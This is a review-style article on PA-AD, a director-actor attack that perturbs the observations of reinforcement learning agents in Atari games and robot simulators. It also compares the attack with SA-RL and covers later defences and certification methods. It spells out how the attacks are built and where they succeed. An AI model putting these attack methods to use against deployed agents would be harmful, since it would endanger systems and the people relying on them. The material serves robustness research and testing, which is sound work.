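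The argument has to treat one state at a time, because mixing two policies in several states at once can make the return rise and then fall. For the same reason, the theorem shows how far to push the policy but not in which direction. In the opening example, raising the probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$ to 0.9 helps the victim if the attacker leaves $s_2$ alone, since the return rises from 5.5 to 5.9. If the attacker also interferes in $s_2$, the same change lowers the return from 2.5 to 0.5. The best direction in one state depends on what the attacker will do in the others, so finding it requires planning.

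### The director and the actor

PA-AD, short for Policy Adversarial Actor Director, divides the attack between two components. The director is a reinforcement learning agent that picks the direction. The actor is an optimisation routine that looks for an observation to match, and it doesn't learn anything. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The director observes the true state $s_t$ and proposes a direction $\hat a_t$.
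2. The actor searches the $\epsilon$-ball around $s_t$ for an altered observation $\tilde s_t$ that pushes the victim's policy in that direction.
3. The victim observes $\tilde s_t$, acts, and receives a reward $r_t$.
4. The director receives $-r_t$ and updates its own policy, using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

What counts as a direction depends on the victim. A deterministic victim, such as a DQN agent, always takes its highest-ranked action, so the director only has to name a target action. The actor then maximises the target's lead over its closest rival:

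$$\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a|\tilde s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a|\tilde s)\Big].$$

If the lead is positive, the victim takes the target action. If no permitted observation makes the lead positive, the victim takes another action, and the director learns from the result. In an Atari game, the director chooses from at most 18 actions at each step. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes PA-AD as an attacker that selects the worst action and then uses a targeted FGSM attack to induce it.

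A stochastic victim samples its action, so the director has to propose a direction in the space of action probabilities. This is a list of numbers, one per action, that add up to zero because any probability gained by one action must come from the others. The actor should find the observation that moves the policy furthest in exactly that direction. Few observations satisfy the condition exactly, and searching among them is hard, so PA-AD maximises a relaxed objective:

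$$\|\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)-\pi(\cdot|s)\|+\lambda\,\mathrm{cos}\big(\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)-\pi(\cdot|s),\,\hat a\big).$$

The first term rewards distance. The second is the cosine of the angle between the actual and specified directions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda=1$, the value Sun and colleagues used, a shift of 0.6 that is 60 degrees off course scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, the same as a shift of 0.1 in exactly the right direction. The actor may therefore return a large shift in a different direction from the one the director specified. Varying $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 made little difference in the four tasks Sun and colleagues tested.

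When the victim's actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the director proposes a target action and the actor looks for the observation that brings the victim's action closest to it. If the victim samples its actions from a normal distribution, the actor can either move the mean toward the target or try to match the whole distribution to a narrow one around the target.

The division also means that even an untrained director does about as much damage as the maximal action difference attack, because the actor always pushes the policy as far as it can. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) credits the division with making attacks on high-dimensional inputs such as Atari images manageable. The division becomes a disadvantage when a task has many more actions than states, and Sun and colleagues recommend SA-RL in that case.

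### What "optimal" means

Sun and colleagues describe PA-AD as "theoretically optimal" on the basis of Theorem 7. If the director finds a best policy in its own MDP, whose rules include the actor, then the director and actor together form a worst attack on the victim. For a stochastic victim, this follows from Theorem 4. Some worst policy lies on the outermost boundary, so in each state the director can name the direction that leads to it, and an exact actor will push the victim there. For a deterministic victim, the proof is simpler and doesn't need the boundary. A worst attack makes the victim take some reachable action in each state, and the director can name that action.

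The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the director's best policy. Deep reinforcement learning often settles on a mediocre policy, especially in large tasks, and this is as likely for the director as for any other agent. SA-RL has an equivalent guarantee and the same problem. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they distinguish the optimality of the formulation from the approximate optimality reached in practice.

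The proofs also assume a finite MDP and an actor that solves its problem exactly. But the robots in the experiments have continuous states and actions, and the standard implementation takes a single FGSM step, which can miss an observation that would have worked. For stochastic victims, the relaxed objective adds more error. Sun and colleagues argue that these errors matter less than the difficulty of training an attacker in a much larger MDP. That is plausible for images, but it is an empirical claim that Theorem 7 doesn't support.

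McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, list PA-AD among the provably optimal attacks, writing that it "retains guarantees of optimality". This is accurate for the formulation. They also proved that an attacker can compute a worst-case attack in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the victim's policy, even if the attacker can alter states, actions and rewards as well as observations. The attacker can therefore find a true worst case if the task fits in a table, but a table of every possible Atari screen would be far too large.

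Because of the gap between theory and training, a PA-AD test can prove that an agent is fragile but not that it is robust. If PA-AD drives the return down to 100, the worst case is 100 or lower. If the return stays high, the agent may be robust, or the director may have failed to learn. Sun and colleagues write that agents that do well under PA-AD are "very likely to be robust against other attack methods", but only experiments with other attacks can support that claim.

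### Three small tests

Sun and colleagues tested how close PA-AD gets to the worst case on tasks small enough to judge the answer. One was an MDP with two states and three actions, in which the attacker could shift the action probabilities in one state by a distance of up to 0.2. Every attack they tested pushed the policy to the edge of the permitted disc, but to different points on it. Only PA-AD reached the point with the lowest value, while the attacks that suppressed the best action, promoted the worst one or maximised the change did not.

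In CartPole, where the victim observes four numbers and has two actions, PA-AD and SA-RL found equally strong attacks on an A2C agent, and PA-AD found its attack sooner. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that both found the worst attack, because SA-RL should be able to find it in such a small task. The result supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, since both attackers could have stopped at the same inferior solution.

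MountainCar is a clearer test because its lowest possible return is known to be −200. PA-AD reduced a DQN agent's return to −199.45, while SA-RL reached only −128 in the same number of training steps. Each observation in this task is just two numbers, so the size of the attacker's action can't explain SA-RL's failure. Sun and colleagues attribute it to sparse rewards, which give the attacker little to learn from, and argue that PA-AD copes better because it tries only full pushes. SA-RL also has a guarantee of optimality, so the result shows that such a guarantee doesn't ensure a strong attack in practice.

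The three tests are too easy to show that the relaxed objective for stochastic victims still finds the worst attack, though Sun and colleagues present them as evidence that it does. In the two-state MDP, the attackers altered the action probabilities directly, and on a disc every direction allows a push of the same length, so the actor never has to trade distance against direction. CartPole has only two actions, so the policy can move only towards one or the other. The cosine is then always 1 or −1, and with $\lambda=1$ any push in the right direction scores higher than any push in the wrong one. The MountainCar victim was a DQN agent, for which the method doesn't need the relaxation. A harder test would use a stochastic victim with many actions and a known worst case.

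### Who can use the attack

Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD requires access to the victim's network, which an outsider rarely has. Without it, the attacker could run PA-AD against a substitute agent, as Sandy Huang and colleagues did with their simpler attack in 2017. Sun and colleagues left this version for future work and noted that their guarantee of optimality would not cover it.

Their main reply, taken from their ethics statement, is that the method helps defenders more than attackers because defenders have full access to their own agents. They also point out that the SA-RL paper used its attacker for adversarial training without using the victim's weights, even though the trainer has them.

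The reply is convincing as far as testing goes, and the amount of training the director needs strengthens it. The director needed 5 million frames of play against each DQN victim and 10 million against each A2C victim, with access to the true state and the victim's reward at every step. An owner can run that many games in a simulator, but an intruder could hardly do so on someone else's live system. Someone who stole the weights and had a good simulator could still prepare the attack in private.

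The ethics statement is less convincing on defence. It suggests that an agent trained against PA-AD could withstand any other attack with the same perturbation limit. But Theorem 7 assumes that the victim's policy is fixed, and adversarial training keeps changing it. Each update can create weaknesses that the current director has not yet learned to exploit, so the trained agent should be tested with a new attack, trained from scratch against its final policy.

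## What the attack did to trained agents, and later attacks and defences (2021–2026)

Sun and colleagues first ran PA-AD against DQN and A2C agents in Atari games and PPO agents controlling simulated robots, none of which had any special defence. Tiny changes were enough to ruin the Atari agents' performance. A DQN agent's return fell from 21 to −21 in Pong with $\epsilon=0.0002$, and from 46,278 to 0 in RoadRunner with $\epsilon=0.0005$. The "no planning" column below gives the agent's lowest return under any of the earlier step-by-step attacks.

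| Agent and task | ε | No attack | Random noise | No planning | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
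| PPO, Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| PPO, Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

How much planning helped depended on the game. In Boxing and RoadRunner, PA-AD did far more damage than any step-by-step attack. In Seaquest it did barely more than the best step-by-step attack, and in Pong a step-by-step attack was enough to make the agent lose badly. SA-RL hardly affected the Atari agents after the same number of training steps, which is consistent with how hard it is to learn to output a whole image.

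The abstract says that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks, but on HalfCheetah SA-RL reduced the return to −660 and PA-AD only to −356. The body of the paper more accurately says "in most cases".

The PA-AD figures for the robots come from the strongest of 50 trained attackers, which is sensible when looking for the worst case, but most attackers are much weaker. On Walker, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings. About a fifth produced a PA-AD attacker that brought the return below 2,000. Only one produced an SA-RL attacker that did so, and most SA-RL attackers left the agent with 4,000 to 4,500. Someone who trained only one attacker would probably have concluded that the agent was robust.

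Like the smallest perturbations in Sandy Huang's 2017 experiments, most of these changes are too fine for an 8-bit image to store. Sun and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of a shade. An attacker probably has to make changes this small inside the program rather than by tampering with the screen or camera. Only one of the 13 Atari tests on undefended agents allowed a change of more than a full shade.

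Tests at 1/255 and 3/255, which allow changes of one and three shades, don't have this problem, and undefended agents fail them too. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, also from Huang's group, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested DQN agents on four games at 3/255. Ordinary ten-step PGD, which does no planning, harmed the undefended agents more than PA-AD did. PGD reduced the return to 0 in Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner and to −21 in Pong, while PA-AD reduced it to 4.7, 102, 203 and −19 respectively. One possible reason is that PA-AD's standard actor takes a single gradient step, while PGD took ten. An attacker has little need to plan when the limit is large enough to make an undefended agent choose badly at every step.

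### Agents trained to withstand attack

Planning matters more against agents that are hard to fool at any single step. Sun and colleagues tested three kinds of defended PPO agent. SA-PPO, which uses a method from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, penalizes the network for changing its action when its input changes slightly. ATLA, from the SA-RL paper, alternates between training the agent and training an SA-RL attacker against it. PA-ATLA, which Sun and colleagues introduced, does the same with a PA-AD attacker.

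| Task | Agent | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,076 | 856 |
| | ATLA | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| | ATLA | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
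| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| | ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

PA-AD exposed weaknesses that SA-RL did not. On Ant, the ATLA agent earned a reward of 3,765 under SA-RL, the attack it had trained against, but only 220 under PA-AD. The PA-ATLA agent earned 2,986 under PA-AD.

Part of PA-ATLA's advantage comes from being tested against the attack it was trained on. In all four tasks, it did better than ATLA against PA-AD but worse against SA-RL. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent's return was 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL. The lower figure, its worst known return, is still better than ATLA's 1,232, but by a much smaller margin. Sun and colleagues ranked the agents by their average return across all attacks, including random noise, but the lowest return matters more for an agent that may face a determined attacker.

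The Atari results were mixed. In BankHeist, SA-DQN, the DQN version of SA-PPO, had a return of 1,237 both without an attack and under PA-AD at 1/255. RADIAL, a method by Oikarinen and colleagues, calculates how far the network's outputs could move anywhere in the $\epsilon$-ball and trains the agent to keep harmful shifts small. In RoadRunner, a RADIAL-DQN agent kept 38,214 of its 39,102 points at 1/255 but only 1,366 at 3/255. A RADIAL agent trained with A3C scored lower without an attack, at 30,854, but kept 29,768 points at 3/255.

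These agents had an easier task than the undefended ones. They saw one frame at a time instead of the standard four, and SA-DQN could choose from at most six actions. In the standard BankHeist setup, PA-AD at 3/255 cut the score of an undefended A2C agent from 1,228 to 284, and that of an agent trained with PA-ATLA from 1,076 to 757.

### Why agents are easier to fool than classifiers

Sun and colleagues attribute some of this fragility to how DQN agents learn. A classifier's loss rewards it for scoring the correct label well above the others, whereas DQN's loss only rewards accurate Q-values. If two actions are worth 10.0 and 9.9, an accurate network keeps them just 0.1 apart, so a small change to the input can reverse their order. Sun and colleagues also point to network size, because larger networks tend to be more robust. The usual DQN has five layers, while an image classifier may have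 100.

To test the idea, they compared a Pong agent with a classifier of similar design trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. For each input, they picked a random wrong action or label and ran 100 steps of PGD, with $\epsilon=0.005$, to make the network output it. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on the agent and 15% on the classifier.

The difference is large, but the test covers only one agent and one classifier. Because the two networks were similar, it doesn't show whether network size matters. Input size may explain part of the difference, because a standard CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, about a ninth as many as an Atari input, and an attacker gains from having more numbers to change. A changed action also isn't always harmful. Liang and colleagues looked for the Pong frames in which the choice of action mattered most and least. The choice mattered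 when the ball was near the paddle and made little difference in the least important frame. An agent may be easiest to fool when the wrong action does it little harm.

The argument about DQN's loss also can't explain the robots' failures. PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing Q-values, and the robots' actions are continuous.

### Training for the worst case without an attacker

Training a new attacker alongside the agent roughly doubles the amount of experience needed. Liang and colleagues avoided this with WocaR-RL, short for Worst-case-aware Robust RL. It trains a second critic to estimate what the agent would earn under the worst attack:

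$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some permitted change to the observation could make the agent take in state $s'$. The trainer can estimate this set from the agent's network without running any attacks. The agent then learns to prefer actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. A penalty also discourages it from changing its action under small perturbations, especially in states where the choice of action matters more.

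Under a deterministic policy, two routes home may earn the same reward even though one passes close to a bomb. A penalty on changed actions makes the agent steadier on either route, while the worst-case critic gives it a reason to take the safer one.

WocaR-RL trained its Hopper agent in 2 million steps, compared with 5 million for PA-ATLA. Under PA-AD, its agents earned 3,164 on Ant, 4,269 on HalfCheetah and 2,722 on Walker, all somewhat more than PA-ATLA's. Its Walker agent learned to lower its body, while PA-ATLA's hopped on one leg. Liang and colleagues suggested that the hopping agent may have adapted too closely to one attacker. On Atari, PA-AD still cut the WocaR agent's return in RoadRunner at 3/255 from 44,156 to 8,239. Liang and colleagues also found that PA-AD cut SA-DQN's return in BankHeist at 1/255 from 1,245 to 1,054.

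### Attacks that change slowly, and attackers that aren't the worst

The usual perturbation limit lets an attacker push one way at one step and the opposite way at the next. Real disturbances, such as wind, tend to persist. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, added a second limit on how much the perturbation $p_t$ may change between steps:

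$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, so reversing a full push takes ten steps.

Every attack that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first, so the extra limit cannot make the worst possible attack more damaging. Yet it helped the attackers that Liang and colleagues trained with PA-AD. Against a WocaR agent, these attackers did well with $\bar\epsilon=0.02$ and less well as $\bar\epsilon$ grew, so the attackers with looser limits must have missed stronger attacks available to them. This is direct evidence that PA-AD can fail to find the worst possible attack.

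Their defence, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agents and attackers. Each new agent trains against a mixture of the existing attackers, and each new attacker trains against a mixture of the agents. This makes it harder for an agent to specialise in one opponent. Under slowly changing attacks on five robots, GRAD agents earned 45% more reward on average than the strongest earlier defence. When the limit applied to the average perturbation over the last ten steps, GRAD earned 2,736 on Humanoid, compared with 2,017 for WocaR and 1,573 for PA-ATLA. But GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps and the ATLA baselines trained for 2 or 10 million, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

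In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), Huang's group then questioned whether agents should prepare for the worst case, because a real attacker may have to get past protected sensors and may never learn the best attack. An agent trained for the worst case earns a lower return than it could when the attack is weak or absent. Their method, PROTECTED, trains a small set of policies, none of which is redundant given the others. After deployment, the agent picks one for each episode and gradually favours those that earn more.

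They measured success by regret, which is the return the agent loses by not having used the best policy from the start. They proved that no algorithm can always keep regret low when the comparison includes every possible policy. With a fixed set of $n$ policies, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret after $T$ episodes is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{n\log n}{T}}.$$

For five policies, this guarantees an average loss below 10% of the maximum return only after about 3,200 episodes, which would be little help if an attacker could destroy a robot in one episode. Adaptation may be much faster in practice, and Liu and colleagues report better returns in MuJoCo both with and without attacks.

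### The 2025 retest

Most of these comparisons come from one research group, which trained both the agents and the attackers. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, by researchers at Honda and several Japanese institutions, repeated many of them with newly trained agents. It tested each agent with PA-AD and SA-RL and trained each attacker with two algorithms, PPO and SAC. The table compares the lowest return on Ant under any attack in the Maryland group's papers and in the 2025 paper.

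| Ant agent | Maryland tests | 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended PPO | −2,580 | −404 |
| SA-PPO | −1,296 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 220 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 2,986 | 2,700 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,164 | −637 |

In the retest, SA-PPO went from the weakest defence to the strongest, and WocaR did the reverse. The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because the retest used different agents and only 20 episodes per attack. But they do suggest that two training runs of the same defence can differ as much as two defences. The attacker's learning algorithm also mattered. Under PA-AD, the WocaR agent scored 896 when the attack's director learned with PPO, but −637 when the director learned with SAC.

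The retest also gives the fairest comparison of PA-AD and SA-RL, covering ten kinds of agent on four tasks. The stronger of SA-RL's two trained versions did more damage than the stronger of PA-AD's in 24 of the 40 cases. SA-RL was ahead in 17 of the 20 cases on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while PA-AD was ahead in 13 of the 20 on Walker2d and Ant. Many of the margins are small. These results don't support a general claim that PA-AD is stronger on robots, but they don't affect its advantage on images.

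Fragility also varied by task. On Hopper, an undefended agent trained with SAC had a normal return of 3,199 and never fell below 2,979. On Ant, random noise alone cut an undefended SAC agent's return from 6,583 to 996, and SA-RL cut it to −1,953.

The paper's own defence, VALT, trains off-policy, so it can reuse stored experience. Because the attacker gains whatever the agent loses, the agent's critic can serve as the attacker's with the sign reversed, and the attacker needs no experience of its own. After 3 million training steps on Ant, one version of VALT earned 6,719 without an attack and at least 2,757 under every attack tested. PA-ATLA's lowest return was about the same, 2,700, after 20 million steps. The most damaging attack on this VALT agent was PGD guided by the agent's own Q-values, rather than PA-AD or SA-RL.

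Training only on attacked observations made VALT too pessimistic to learn the Ant task, so the researchers mixed in unattacked ones. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the wider problem. An attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, leaving the agent nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak teaches it little. The most damaging attack is therefore useful for testing an agent but not necessarily best for training it.

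Claims that newer attacks beat PA-AD need care, because the name doesn't always refer to the same method. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that plan with a learned model of what they see, describes PA-AD as a network that outputs the change to the image directly. That is how SA-RL works, and the description leaves out PA-AD's division between director and actor, which made attacks on images practical. Beating this version would not show that an attack is stronger than the one Sun and colleagues designed.

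### Upper and lower bounds

The return under an attack $h$, written $J(\pi_h)$, is an upper bound on the agent's worst possible return. A certificate is a proof that no permitted attack can push the return below some number $L$, so it gives a lower bound:

$$L\;\le\;\min_{h'}J(\pi_{h'})\;\le\;J(\pi_h).$$

WocaR's critic estimates a lower bound on the agent's worst-case value under attack. Suppose an attacker can make the agent take actions worth 10 or 7, so the worst-case value is 7. If the estimated set of actions wrongly includes one worth 2, the result will be too low, but extra actions can't make it too high. Liang and colleagues proved that their equation gives a lower bound when the set is too large in this way. In their experiments, however, a neural network learns the values from samples and can make errors in either direction. Its output therefore isn't a guaranteed lower bound,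 although it followed the trend of the measured returns under attack.

A program can certify a single decision by calculating bounds on a DQN's outputs over the whole $\epsilon$-ball and checking that no permitted input would change the chosen action. At $\epsilon = 1/255$, the original SA-DQN agents passed this check on every frame in Pong and Freeway, over 98% of frames in BankHeist and over 47% in RoadRunner. PA-AD achieved nothing against the BankHeist agent because there were almost no frames on which it could change the agent's action.

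If a deterministic agent passes the check on every frame it could meet, an attack can't change its return. Otherwise, the return isn't guaranteed, because, as Liang and colleagues note, checks on individual actions don't account for where one wrong action may lead. The method also doesn't work for continuous actions. Kumar and colleagues (2022) and Wu and colleagues (2022) certify trained policies with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the inputs to limit the effect of any small deliberate change. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) concerns lower bounds for agents whose goals give extra weight to bad outcomes.

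A certificate also applies only to the network it was calculated for. When Liang and colleagues tested an SA-DQN agent in Freeway at 1/255, PA-AD cut its return from 30 to 20.1. Although this agent came from the same training method, it must have failed the check on some frames, because an agent that passed on every frame could not have lost any return.
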